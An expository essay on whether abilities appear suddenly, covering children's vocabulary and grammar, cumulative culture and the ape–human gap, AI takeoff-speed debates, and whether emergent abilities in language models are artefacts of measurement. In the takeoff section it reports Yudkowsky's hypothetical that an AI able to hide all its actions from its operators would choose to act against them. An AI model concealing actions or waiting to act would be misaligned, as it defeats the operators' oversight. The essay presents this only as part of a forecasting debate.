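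Most children start to combine words when they can say about 50 to 100 of them. In *On the Inseparability of Grammar and the Lexicon*, Bates and Goodman (1997) argue that grammar still depends on vocabulary long after that. Much of their evidence comes from the parents of 1,800 children learning English. The parents went through a list of 680 words and ticked the ones their child used. They also chose which sentence in each of 37 pairs, such as "kitty sleeping" and "kitty is sleeping", sounded more like their child.

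Among children aged 16 to 30 months, vocabulary size and grammar scores had a correlation of 0.84. Vocabulary alone accounted for about 71% of the variation in grammar scores, and age alone for about 39%. Adding age to vocabulary explained less than one further percentage point. The relationship between vocabulary and grammar was curved, with grammar scores rising faster at larger vocabularies.

Bates and Goodman checked several ways the relationship between vocabulary and grammar could be an artefact. Some items on the word list, such as "the" and "is", are themselves part of grammar, but leaving them out did not weaken the relationship. A study of Italian, with its own word list and sentences, found a similar curve, as did a study that followed 27 children month by month. One of these children had 315 words at 17 months and another had only 272 at 30 months, but both had about the level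 of grammar expected from their vocabulary.

Bates and Goodman found that children's grammar stayed close to their vocabulary throughout. If a minimum vocabulary merely allowed grammar to start, children who had passed that minimum would differ more and more in grammar, but they did not. Such a spread does appear between understanding words and speaking them. Some children understand more than 200 words and say almost none, while others with the same understanding talk a lot.

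The phrase "critical mass" better fits the evidence on past-tense errors. English-speaking children often say "came" and "went" correctly at first, and later make errors such as "comed" and "goed". Marchman and Bates found in 1994 that these errors become more common as children learn more verbs, and increase faster than a constant error rate would predict. An artificial neural network trained on past tenses went through similar stages without any separate mechanism for rules. Children plausibly need to hear many verbs ending in "-ed" before they extend the pattern to new ones. But the errors increase over a range of vocabulary sizes, and there is no known number of verbs at which every child starts to make them.

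The upward bend in the grammar scores may also come partly from the questionnaire, which has 37 sentence pairs. If few of the pairs are easy, as with the words in McMurray's model, scores will rise slowly and then quickly, even when the child's knowledge of grammar grows at a constant rate.

Braginsky, Yurovsky and colleagues (2015), in *Developmental Changes in the Relationship Between Grammar and the Lexicon*, used a much larger collection of these questionnaires called Wordbank. Their data covered 19,822 children aged 16 to 32 months who were learning English, Spanish, Norwegian or Danish. Grammar followed vocabulary closely in all four languages, but among children with the same size vocabulary, older ones tended to use more complex sentences. The effect of age was small for word forms such as "feet" and "ran", and largest for sentence structure, as in "doggie on table" instead of "doggie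 table". Building sentences therefore requires more than knowing enough words. Older children may have better working memory, more experience of hearing sentences, or a more mature capacity for grammar, but researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations using the questionnaires.

### The dispute over cause

A larger vocabulary could help children learn grammar if they find patterns by comparing stored phrases. Grammar could also help them learn words. A child who sees a cat and a dog running and hears "the cat is fleeing the dog" can use the order of the nouns to work out that "flee" doesn't mean "chase". Or both could depend on something else, such as how much speech a child hears. Bates and Goodman accept that their correlations don't settle this, though they favour a single learning system for both.

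In *The separability of early vocabulary and grammar knowledge*, Donnelly, Kidd and colleagues (2025) tested whether vocabulary and grammar are a single ability. Their statistical method allowed for uneven scoring scales, which can otherwise make one ability look like two. Vocabulary and grammar were strongly related but separable by age two, and under some conditions by 18 months. This is evidence against treating grammar as nothing more than vocabulary, but one could still cause the other.

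Bilingual children provide more evidence, because the same child can be ahead in one language and behind in the other. *What explains the correlation between growth in vocabulary and grammar* followed 90 children learning Spanish and English from 30 to 48 months of age. Within each language, children whose vocabulary grew quickly also improved quickly in grammar. That would happen if learning words drove grammar, but also if children heard more of one language than the other. In *What can bilingual children tell us about the developmental relationship between vocabulary*, Valentini and Serratrice (2021) found that vocabulary and grammar were still correlated in school-age bilingual children, but their rates of growth were not. The close link may therefore be limited to early childhood.

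Older children who start a new language from nothing, as many do after an international adoption, make it easier to separate the effects of age from those of knowing the language. Coffey and Snedeker (2024) compared the vocabularies of infants and older learners for this purpose in *Disentangling the roles of age and knowledge in early language acquisition*. The same comparison would work for grammar. A five-year-old with 100 words of a new language should build sentences much like those of a toddler with 100 words if grammar depends mainly on vocabulary, but much more advanced ones if it depends on age.

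### A connected core of words at about age seven

*Multiplex model of mental lexicon reveals explosive learning in humans* (Stella, Beckage and colleagues, 2018) reports a much sharper change, this one in the network of links between words. The network has 8,531 English words and four kinds of link. Two words are linked if one makes people think of the other, if they are synonyms, if one is a type of the other (a cat is an animal), or if they sound alike.

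The researchers looked for a cluster in which every word can be reached from every other by following only one kind of link, whichever of the four kinds is used. The full network has only one such cluster of more than two words. It contains 1,173 words, and Stella and colleagues regard it as the core of the mental lexicon, the store of words in a person's mind.

They then added the words in the order in which people learn them, according to adults' estimates, with some random variation to represent individual differences. The core appeared at an average age of 7.7 years, after about 2,500 words. Each time, it appeared when a single word was added, and the average jump was 420 words. The table compares these results with those for other orders.

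| Order of adding words | Estimated age | Random | Most frequent first | Shortest first | Most links first | Most meanings first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average jump, in words | 420 | 30 | 280 | 330 | 430 | 470 |

When words were added in random order, the core also appeared almost four years later. Stella and colleagues conclude that the large jump is a real feature of how people learn language. The comparison with random orders supports this, but the other columns weaken it. Learning the words with the most links or meanings first produces a jump at least as large, so the jump doesn't depend on the particular order children follow.

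Some of the suddenness comes from requiring all four kinds of link at once. If a node has to be connected to the cluster in four independent random networks, each with c links per node, the earlier equation for the giant component's share of the nodes, S = 1 − e^(−cS), becomes

S = (1 − e^(−cS))^4.

The equation's only solution is S = 0 until c reaches about 3.51, where a second solution appears at S ≈ 0.67, so the cluster jumps from nothing to about two thirds of the network. Real word networks are neither random nor independent, and the small jump in random order shows that the equation predicts the size of their jumps poorly. But it explains how a steady increase in links can make a core appear suddenly. Stella and colleagues found no such jump in networks with only one kind of link.

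The core does seem to matter for how adults use words. People typically take 552 milliseconds to recognise a word in the core and 600 to recognise one outside it. Much of this 48-millisecond gap comes from core words having more links, since it shrinks to 13 milliseconds when core words are compared with outside words that have the same number of links.

The evidence about children is weaker because the network's links come from adults and dictionaries, and nobody followed a child's vocabulary to age seven. Stella and colleagues note that reading and reasoning by analogy also improve around that age, but say their study does not test whether the core causes these improvements. The age is also uncertain because the network leaves out most of the 60,000 words an 18-year-old knows. Including more words that children learn early could only make the core appear sooner.

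Studies of real children's networks have so far covered much younger ages. *The Development of Early Phonological Networks* tracked links between similar-sounding words in individual children's vocabularies and found that well-connected words tend to gain more connections. Researchers could extend this to older children by asking them for word associations every few months from age five to ten and checking whether each child's network forms a core within a few weeks.

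Only the core, among the changes reported in this section, is a jump in the quantity the researchers measured, and it disappears when they use one kind of link at a time. The vocabulary spurt mostly disappears when researchers examine the rate of learning instead of the number of words. The relationship between vocabulary and grammar holds across languages and different ways of counting words, but it is gradual, and researchers have not yet found a vocabulary size at which grammar suddenly begins on any measure.

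## Cumulative culture and the argument from the ape–human gap to machines

Children learn words, counting, cooking and eventually physics from people who learned them from earlier generations. Each generation keeps what its predecessors worked out and adds to it, until people have tools and knowledge that nobody could have produced alone. Researchers call this cumulative culture. Chimpanzees also learn from each other, but their traditions, such as nut-cracking, have stayed simple. The difference is so large that some researchers think our ancestors crossed a threshold, and people who study AI disagree about whether machines will cross a similar one.

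### Three times as many neurons

According to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*, a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, compared with an estimated 28 billion in a chimpanzee's and 33 billion in a gorilla's. The total number is not all that matters. An elephant has about 251 billion neurons, but only 5.6 billion of them are in the cerebral cortex, far fewer than in a human.

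Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, argues that the human brain is an enlarged primate brain, not a new kind of brain. Her group broke brain tissue down into a uniform mixture, counted the cells, and found that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. The cortex makes up 82% of the human brain's mass but has only 19% of its neurons, a share similar to that in other mammals. Human brains look oversized for human bodies when compared with those of great apes, but Herculano-Houzel attributes this to the apes having unusually large bodies for their brains. Compared with the other primates she studied, the human brain is within 10% of the expected size. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that a shortage of energy limits how many neurons other primates have, and that human ancestors somehow overcame this limit.

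Human brains have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzee brains, on much the same plan, yet humans build spacecraft while chimpanzees crack nuts. Two species are not enough to confirm this apparent threshold, and the species in between are extinct. One of them, *Homo erectus*, had a brain more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's and made hand axes. Brain size alone also doesn't easily explain the timing. People with brains about as large as ours lived for at least 200,000 years before anyone farmed, so whatever made the difference took a long time to build up.

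### Minds and atomic piles

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) compared minds to atomic piles, an early kind of nuclear reactor. A neutron entering a pile can split an atom, releasing more neutrons that can split more atoms. Let R be the average number of further neutrons that each neutron leads to. The chain reaction dies away if R is below 1, but can keep growing until it destroys the pile if R is above 1. A larger pile has a higher R because a smaller share of its neutrons escapes.

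Turing thought that most human minds were "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to one of them leads on average to less than one idea in reply. In a small proportion of minds, the "supercritical" ones, an idea may lead to further ideas and grow into a whole theory. Animal minds seemed to him "very definitely subcritical", and he asked whether anyone could make a supercritical machine. He had no measurements of how many ideas any mind produces in reply, and said that the comparison was not a convincing argument.

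If the number of further ideas varies randomly in the same way as the number of links in a random graph, the mathematics is the same as for the search through a random network, and the giant-component equation gives the chance that a chain never dies out. Close to the threshold, growth and decline take many rounds to become obvious. After 100 rounds, an R of 0.999 leaves 90% of the original activity, and an R of 1.001 increases it to 110%. After 10,000 rounds, activity has fallen to 1/22,000 of its original level with the lower R and grown 22,000-fold with the higher one. A reactor can complete 10,000 rounds in minutes, whereas 10,000 human generations take about 250,000 years.

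### How accurately people copy

In culture, many people build on one another's ideas. Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, modelled a population that gains ideas by inventing them from scratch, modifying old ones and combining them, and loses ideas when nobody copies them properly.

A simplified version shows where a threshold can come from. Suppose each idea has a probability f of surviving into the next generation, and each surviving idea leads to an average of g new ones. The number of ideas is then multiplied each generation by

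R = f(1 + g).

Suppose people also invent i ideas from nothing in each generation. The stock of ideas settles at i/(1 − R) if R is below 1 and grows without limit if R is above 1. The table uses made-up values (g = 0.05 and i = 1) and assumes no ideas at the start. These values give a threshold of about 95.2%.

| Chance that an idea survives, f | 90% | 94% | 95% | 96% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
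| R | 0.945 | 0.987 | 0.998 | 1.008 | 1.029 |
| Ideas after 100 generations | 18 | 56 | 89 | 152 | 567 |
| Ideas after 1,000 generations | 18 | 77 | 367 | 361,000 | 90 trillion |

After 100 generations, the stock of ideas rises steeply but smoothly with copying accuracy. The threshold at 95.2% is not apparent at that point, but it is obvious after 1,000 generations. The largest numbers of ideas are impossible because people would run out of time and memory long before reaching them. But two populations that copy almost equally well can still end up with very different cultures.

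Doubling i doubles every number of ideas in the table but does not change the threshold. This fits one of the main results of Lewis and Laland's full model: small changes in copying accuracy could start cumulative culture, while modification and combination mattered less and invention from nothing seemed unimportant.

Combining ideas can make the threshold sharper, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of ideas. Suppose a population with T ideas gains one idea per generation from scratch and T²/10,000 from combining pairs. If 97% of ideas survive each generation, the stock settles at 38, and if 98% survive, it settles at 100. Above 98%, it never settles, so the long-run outcome jumps from 100 ideas to unlimited growth. At 98.1%, however, rapid growth begins only after roughly 900 generations.

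*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* reports simulations in which brain size and reliance on social learning evolve together. If most individuals already learned from others, large brains and social learning evolved under many conditions once copying accuracy passed 85%. If most individuals started by learning alone, accuracy had to be close to 100%. Copying helps little when nobody knows anything worth copying, so a species can remain without culture even though it would do better with it. The researchers set up the model to make social learning hard to evolve, and warn that this may exaggerate the result.

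Experiments with people suggest that exact copying is less important than the models imply. In *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, people in a chain took turns building baskets to carry as much rice as possible. Some received teaching or could imitate the previous builder, and others could only examine finished baskets. Those who only saw baskets copied them fairly inaccurately, but the amount of rice their baskets held increased just as much. If the previous basket had performed badly, people chose different materials. In the simplified model, f should therefore be the chance that a useful result survives, which can be high even when people copy the details badly.

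Some animals also improve on what earlier individuals did. Pigeons can gradually find better routes home as new birds replace experienced ones, and *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* notes that researchers often count this as a limited form of cumulative culture. But a route can only get so short, so the improvements soon stop and don't lead to further ideas.

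### How many people there are to learn from

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) used the case of Tasmania to propose that population size may have a threshold too. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut the island off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians on the mainland had hundreds more. At the Rocky Cape site, the ratio of stone to bone tools rose from 3:1 to 15:1 over 3,000 years, and bone tools disappeared from the record about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappeared a little earlier, although some archaeologists think they had come from the stomachs of seals.

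In Henrich's model, each of N people tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most do worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment. Their results follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of high values. The peak of the curve is α below the skill of the best person, and β measures how spread out the results are. The best of N attempts is on average β(0.577 + ln N) above the peak. The average skill of the group therefore changes each generation by

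Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

A larger group makes more attempts, so its best attempt is more likely to make up for the losses in copying. Gains and losses balance at a critical population of

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577).

The population threshold is about 83 people if α/β is 5 and about 616 if it is 7. Skills that are harder to copy have a higher α/β, so a group of 200 would get better at a skill with a ratio of 5 while losing one with a ratio of 7. Henrich sees this pattern in Tasmania, where simple stone tools survived or even improved.

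The change in average skill per generation varies smoothly with population size, even around the critical population. With α/β at 5, average skill falls by about 0.11β per generation in a group of 75 and rises by 0.10β in a group of 92. As with the chain reaction, the difference becomes large only over many generations. The effect across a whole culture is smoother still, because every skill has its own critical population. A tenfold increase in population, from any starting size, lets a group keep skills with an α/β only 2.3 higher. A growing population would therefore gain one skill after another, much as the simulated child in McMurray's model gains words.

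In 2013, Derex and colleagues tested the effect of group size with a computer game. Groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 players could make a simple arrowhead or a more complex fishing net, and could learn from each other's attempts. Larger groups improved their designs more often, lost less of their initial knowledge, and were more likely to keep both skills in use. These results support the direction of the effect, but experiments with groups this small can't show whether there is a threshold at 83 people or at any other size. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of such experiments, also reports more cumulative culture in larger groups and in groups whose members are only partly connected. Some experiments have found no effect of group size.

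Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that the population models work only under implausible conditions and conflict with the archaeological and ethnographic evidence. The model rests on the strong assumption that everyone can identify the best toolmaker and learn from that person. The benefit of a larger group also depends on how results are distributed. With an ordinary bell curve, going from 100 people to 10,000 raises the expected best result only from 2.5 to 3.9 standard deviations above the average.

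Defenders of the model reply that its N is the number of people who learn from each other, not the number in a census, so a small band that trades with its neighbours may have a large N. This is a fair objection to studies that compare toolkits with census figures, but it also makes the model harder to test, since archaeologists rarely know who learned from whom.

### What the gap implies for AI

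Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated whether the ape–human gap is evidence that AI will suddenly become much more powerful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks it is. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects AI to become powerful quickly but continuously. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted that the world economy would double over a full four years before it first doubled in a single year.

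Yudkowsky points out that natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping hand axes and outwitting other people, yet the same brains can build nuclear power stations. Natural selection adds a few genes at a time, so he argues that a fairly small change to a brain like a chimpanzee's can make it useful in a huge range of new tasks. In his view, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the necessary "brain tech" but less than 10% of the impact. An AI system could likewise have nearly all the parts of a much more powerful one but have little effect on the world.

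The size of the gap between chimpanzees and humans depends on what we measure, and the 95% and 10% are not measurements. In the tests that Cantlon and Piantadosi collected, chimpanzees took about 11 times as many trials as young children to learn to pick out the odd object. That is a big difference, but the chimpanzees did learn the task. Yudkowsky points out that no chimpanzees build spaceships that get 10% of the way to the Moon. But a spaceship is a very coarse measure, because thousands of steps all have to succeed, and no human could build one alone either. Much of the gap in achievement comes from culture that people accumulated long after their brains reached their present size.

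Yudkowsky could accept this and still expect a sudden change in AI, because culture grew extremely fast compared with evolution. People went from mediocre at improving their own thinking to building AI in about 10,000 years, and he suggests that the same stage might take AI a month, or even an hour. Ten thousand years is about 1/600 of the time since the human and chimpanzee lines split, and 1/600 of sixty years of AI research would be about five weeks. But this calculation assumes that AI will speed up by the same factor as humans did. Human culture was faster than evolution because learning can change what people do within a lifetime, while comparable genetic changes would take thousands of generations. AI researchers already work at the speed of culture, so the same gain isn't available to them.

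Christiano attributes the gap between apes and humans to a change in what natural selection favoured. Among the ancestors of chimpanzees, it favoured survival and reproduction, not technology, science or the accumulation of culture. Simple changes that would have greatly improved these abilities could therefore go unused for millions of years. Once the abilities began to matter for survival, they improved quickly. Similarly, a runner who takes up hurdling may improve rapidly in the first few weeks, but this doesn't mean that jumping ability has a threshold. AI developers, by contrast, are always trying to make their systems useful. If a simple change would make the systems much more useful, developers should find it while the systems are still weak.

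The simulations in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* partly support this explanation. Natural selection can't favour copying for benefits that arrive many generations later, but a developer can pay for something that doesn't work yet. Turing made a similar point in 1950. He expected experimenters to be faster than evolution because they can trace a weakness to its cause and think of a fix.

Yudkowsky agrees that aiming for general ability should change the shape of the curve, but he objects that this doesn't make it smooth. His example is the neutron multiplication factor, where going from 0.999 to 1.001 has enormous consequences. He also argues that the world can turn a gradual improvement into a sudden effect. An AI system that could hide 95% of its actions from its operators would have reason to wait, since they would catch it if it acted, while one that could hide everything would have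 reason to act. This resembles a step produced by scoring, except that the cutoff is part of the situation, so changing the measure would not remove it.

Christiano's alternative to the chain reaction is a crossover between two sources of progress. In an invented example, human researchers make one unit of progress a year, while AI makes 0.01 units at first and doubles its contribution every year. The total rises by only 31% in the first five years, from 1.01 to 1.32 units, and then more than eightfold in the next five, to 11.24. AI overtakes the humans in the seventh year, but its growth rate doesn't change at that point. Progress can also speed itself up. Christiano describes AI doubling the pace of research in perhaps a year, doubling it again in six months and again in three. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, all of them would happen within two years. Each step is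 continuous, but the process would look like a jump on a graph covering a century.

### Later replies

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo divides Christiano's argument into two claims. The first is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. The second is that people will continually pursue all the simple and powerful changes to AI. Ngo gives the claims probabilities of about 50% and 30% respectively, which he calls very rough.

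Ngo considers three explanations for chimpanzees' lack of culture. He thinks the most likely, at 45%, is Christiano's view that culture would have been useful but natural selection didn't directly favour it. Language, for example, needs both a speaker and a listener, and a speaker may gain little from informing others. Yet many animals help each other, often starting with relatives, and culture could have spread in the same way. Ngo gives 40% to the possibility that culture isn't very useful until a species has good enough general and social skills. Raising copying accuracy from 90% to 95%, for instance, doubles the average number of generations that a skill lasts, from 10 to 20. In that case, even AI developers who always aimed for usefulness could see a steep rise. He gives the remaining 15% to the possibility that cultural skills are too complex for a species like chimpanzees to evolve.

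Ngo also doubts that developers will find every simple improvement early. AI researchers, for example, largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the networks' limitations. If developers overlook an idea while computing power grows, the idea may have a much larger effect when somebody tries it. This is a good reason to expect some jumps. But Ngo's 30% estimate is for the very demanding claim that people will pursue *all* such changes. Christiano's forecast can still hold if developers miss some ideas, as long as no single one is decisive.

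The changes that caused the growth of human culture are also hard to identify. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* points out that people have lived with culture for roughly ten thousand generations, during which natural selection has been adapting them to it. Human children's unusual ability to absorb knowledge may therefore be a result of culture rather than its original cause, and the same is true of large brains and accurate copying. A comparison between living humans and chimpanzees includes all these later adaptations, so the change that started the process may have been much smaller than the present difference, or different in kind.

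Quintin Pope rejects the comparison with evolution altogether in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* A "sharp left turn" is a sudden jump in an AI system's abilities. Pope describes evolution as two learning processes, one inside the other. Each brain learns from experience, but nearly everything it has learned disappears when the animal dies. Evolution then makes a tiny change to the genes, and the next brain starts again. Progress was bound to accelerate once brains could pass on what they had learned. Developers don't train AI this way, so Pope expects no equivalent jump.

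This is a strong reply to the argument from human history, since language models learn from human writing and so have access to accumulated culture from the start. But it doesn't rule out every chain reaction. If AI systems make discoveries that help later systems make more, R could still pass 1, and the growth could be fast because AI generations can be much shorter than human ones.

A continuous rise can also be fast. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski. Tom Davidson's model, which Alexander discusses, predicts that AI will go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and will become significantly superhuman less than a year after that.

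## Emergent abilities in language models and the dispute over measurement

Part of the case for expecting sudden changes in AI comes from graphs that researchers at Google and elsewhere published in 2022. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They added that nobody could predict such an ability by extending the trend from smaller models. On a graph, the score stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above chance.

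They collected results from five families of language models: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Many of the tests used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new question, and the model gets no further training. The table gives the scale at which models first scored clearly above chance. MMLU is a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, including mathematics, history and law. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

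| Task | Model | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| MMLU, all 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| MMLU, 26 subjects | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| MMLU, 30 subjects | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
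| Telling which meaning a word has in context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

A model can score above chance on a task and still fail it most of the time. In the addition results described earlier, the 13-billion-parameter model in the first row was right only 8% of the time. The point at which scores rise above chance is also known only roughly. On MMLU, models trained with about 10^22 operations did no better than guessing, and scores rose above chance somewhere in the next 30- to 50-fold increase in compute.

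Wei and colleagues thought better data or training could lower the scale at which an ability appears. Chinchilla, for example, did well on MMLU with a quarter of Gopher's parameters and similar training compute.

### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that many of these jumps come from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and a mistake in one token doesn't affect the others. An answer of L tokens is then completely right with probability

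p^L.

With ten tokens, the calculation is the same as for the row of ten coins. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 to 0.99 raises the score from 0.11 to 0.35 to 0.90.

To connect this to scale, Schaeffer and colleagues assumed that the loss on each token falls as a power of the number of parameters, N. With constants c and α, where α is negative, the loss is (N/c)^α. Since the loss is minus the logarithm of p, the score is

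p^L = exp(−L(N/c)^α).

The numbers in the table are invented. The loss on each token is 0.8 for the smallest model and halves with every tenfold increase in size.

| Parameters | 100 million | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion | 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a token is right | 45% | 67% | 82% | 90% | 95% |
| Wrong tokens in a ten-token answer | 5.5 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
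| Chance that all ten are right | 0.03% | 1.8% | 14% | 37% | 61% |

On a test with 1,000 questions, the smallest model would usually score zero, because it would get only about one answer in 3,000 right. A researcher could easily conclude that it lacked the ability altogether.

The formula also implies that, with model size on a logarithmic scale, a longer answer moves the curve to the right, towards larger models, without making it steeper. This fits the GPT-3 results, where sums with more digits needed a larger model. But the climb in the table takes several tenfold increases in size. It would look steeper only if the loss on the task fell faster or the researcher tested few sizes in between.

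For example, if each answer is three tokens long and errors are independent, the three-digit addition scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to single-token accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93%. Single-token accuracy rose more slowly per doubling of model size in the second interval than in the first, so the apparent acceleration disappears.

Wei and colleagues had already noticed that a strict measure could hide gradual progress. On six tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer fell as models grew, even among small models whose scores were close to chance. They thought strict scoring only partly explained the jumps, because it doesn't explain why the individual steps of a problem improve when they do. They also pointed out that jumps occur on multiple-choice questions, which don't require a long answer.

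### The three tests

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on arithmetic problems such as multiplying two two-digit numbers or adding two four-digit numbers. When they counted only perfect answers, accuracy on problems with longer answers jumped as the models got larger. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, and the scores improved smoothly. When they gave the models many more problems, even the smallest model got more right than chance would predict.

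In the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) object that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. For example, the sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, and an answer of 2,724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. They also note that the graph of the larger test plots accuracy on a logarithmic scale, which makes a rise from below 10% to almost 100% look modest. Both points are fair, although edit distance does measure what the p^L argument is about. A more basic limitation is that the largest model is 26 times the size of the next largest, so a jump between those sizes could go undetected.

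In the second test, Schaeffer and colleagues looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from many researchers. Their emergence score divides the total change in performance by the median change from one model size to the next. If four model sizes score 5, 10, 20 and 90%, the result is 85/10, or 8.5, whereas a steady rise from 5 to 90% over the same sizes gives 3. At most 5 of the 39 measures in BIG-Bench showed possible jumps. In a separate list compiled by hand, two measures accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. Under one, an answer counts as correct only if it is an exact match, and under the other, only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability.

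The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of all the results used these two measures. If nearly all results used them, nearly all the jumps would too. This is somewhat less of a concern because BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways. Berti and colleagues add that the cutoff for counting a jump, an emergence score of 100, was so strict that it would exclude their example of 5, 10, 20 and 90%.

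Schaeffer and colleagues also rescored some multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA had shown jumps. They used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options, and the jumps disappeared.

In the third test, the researchers created jumps where nobody had reported any. Small networks that compress and reconstruct images get steadily better as they grow. When the researchers counted only images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the networks suddenly seemed to gain an ability. Networks that classify handwritten characters seemed to make the same kind of jump when the researchers gave credit only for several correct classifications in a row. The experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not how many of the jumps in language models arose this way.

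The paper concluded that some claimed abilities appeared to be mirages, but said this did not mean that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Schaeffer went further, telling Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that there was no evidence of a large model being more than the sum of its parts.

The definition that started the dispute combines three questions that can have different answers: whether the curve is discontinuous, whether anyone could have predicted it, and whether the ability is new. Water boils abruptly, but at a predictable temperature. A smooth curve can still surprise people who don't know where it will bend. Fixed handedness is a new property in sugar molecules compared with ammonia, although it doesn't begin at any particular molecule.

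### Is the curve discontinuous?

If scoring rules cause all the jumps, a continuous measure should remove them. Berti and colleagues report that Wei and colleagues found four tasks on which performance still rose sharply under measures that give partial credit: modular arithmetic, naming chemical elements, translating French into English, and converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling.

However, a measure that gives partial credit is not always smooth. BLEU, a common measure for translation, compares runs of one to four words with a reference translation and multiplies the results. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a perfect three-word translation can score zero because it contains no run of four words. The jump in translation may therefore still come from the scoring.

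Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provide stronger evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them repeatedly during training. They plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of size or compute. Scores for models of different sizes fell on the same curve when plotted against loss, but not when plotted against compute.

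Scores improved from the start on eight of the twelve sets of questions. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, which is the uncertainty of guessing among nine equally likely tokens. These four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematical word problems. Another 28 smaller models, trained on at most 500 billion tokens, stayed close to chance on all four.

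Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, for which lower is better. Both showed the same turning point as accuracy. The Brier score had also improved before that point, but a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the questions. If each of the four options is correct equally often, a model that always gives option A a probability of 1 has an average score of 1.5, while a model that always gives each option a probability of one quarter scores 0.75. In Du and colleagues' view, only a score below 0.75 counts as progress on the task.

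They suspect that this also explains LaMDA's smooth Brier scores. They estimate that only the largest LaMDA model beat the score for guessing on the four tasks in the 2023 paper. They had to infer how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the scores, so this estimate is less certain than their own results. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), a review of the dispute, concludes that a continuous measure still has to be compared with a suitable baseline.

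Du and colleagues describe the scores as climbing gradually, not jumping, once the loss is below 2.2. Their formula sets the gain over chance to zero above that threshold and lets it grow below, so the curve has a corner there, as does the curve for the size of a random graph's giant component. The scores would also fit a smooth crossover with a long, low tail of small gains before the threshold. Even on MMLU's 14,042 test questions, luck alone moves a score by about 0.4 percentage points, so a smaller gain before the threshold would be hard to see.

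Training the same model many times has produced evidence of a real gap in ability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Networks of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training examples. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. The share in the successful group rose gradually with network size.

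Training only one model at each size can make this gradual change look like a jump. Suppose the chance of success is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% at five sizes, and a company trains one model at each. The company has a 57% chance of seeing a clean switch from failure to success, at a size that depends on luck. The example of the ten children showed the reverse, because the group average hid each child's sudden improvement.

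Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the scoring method had produced the two groups. They replaced exact matching with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer, and the groups remained. They found a similar pattern on MMLU when they reset the last layers of a language model with half a billion parameters and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and exam questions. With 5% exam questions, most runs scored near zero because they didn't produce a valid option. With 10%, one group still failed while the other reached at least 25%, and with more than 20%, all runs scored around chance or above. A larger model had no failing group at 10%. Much of the sudden improvement therefore came from learning to answer in the required format rather than from learning the material the exam is meant to test.

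Performance also changed abruptly with network size. No one-layer network learned to add the longer numbers, and highly successful runs first appeared at three layers. But most runs succeeded only at much larger sizes, so a graph with one run per size would put the threshold in the wrong place.

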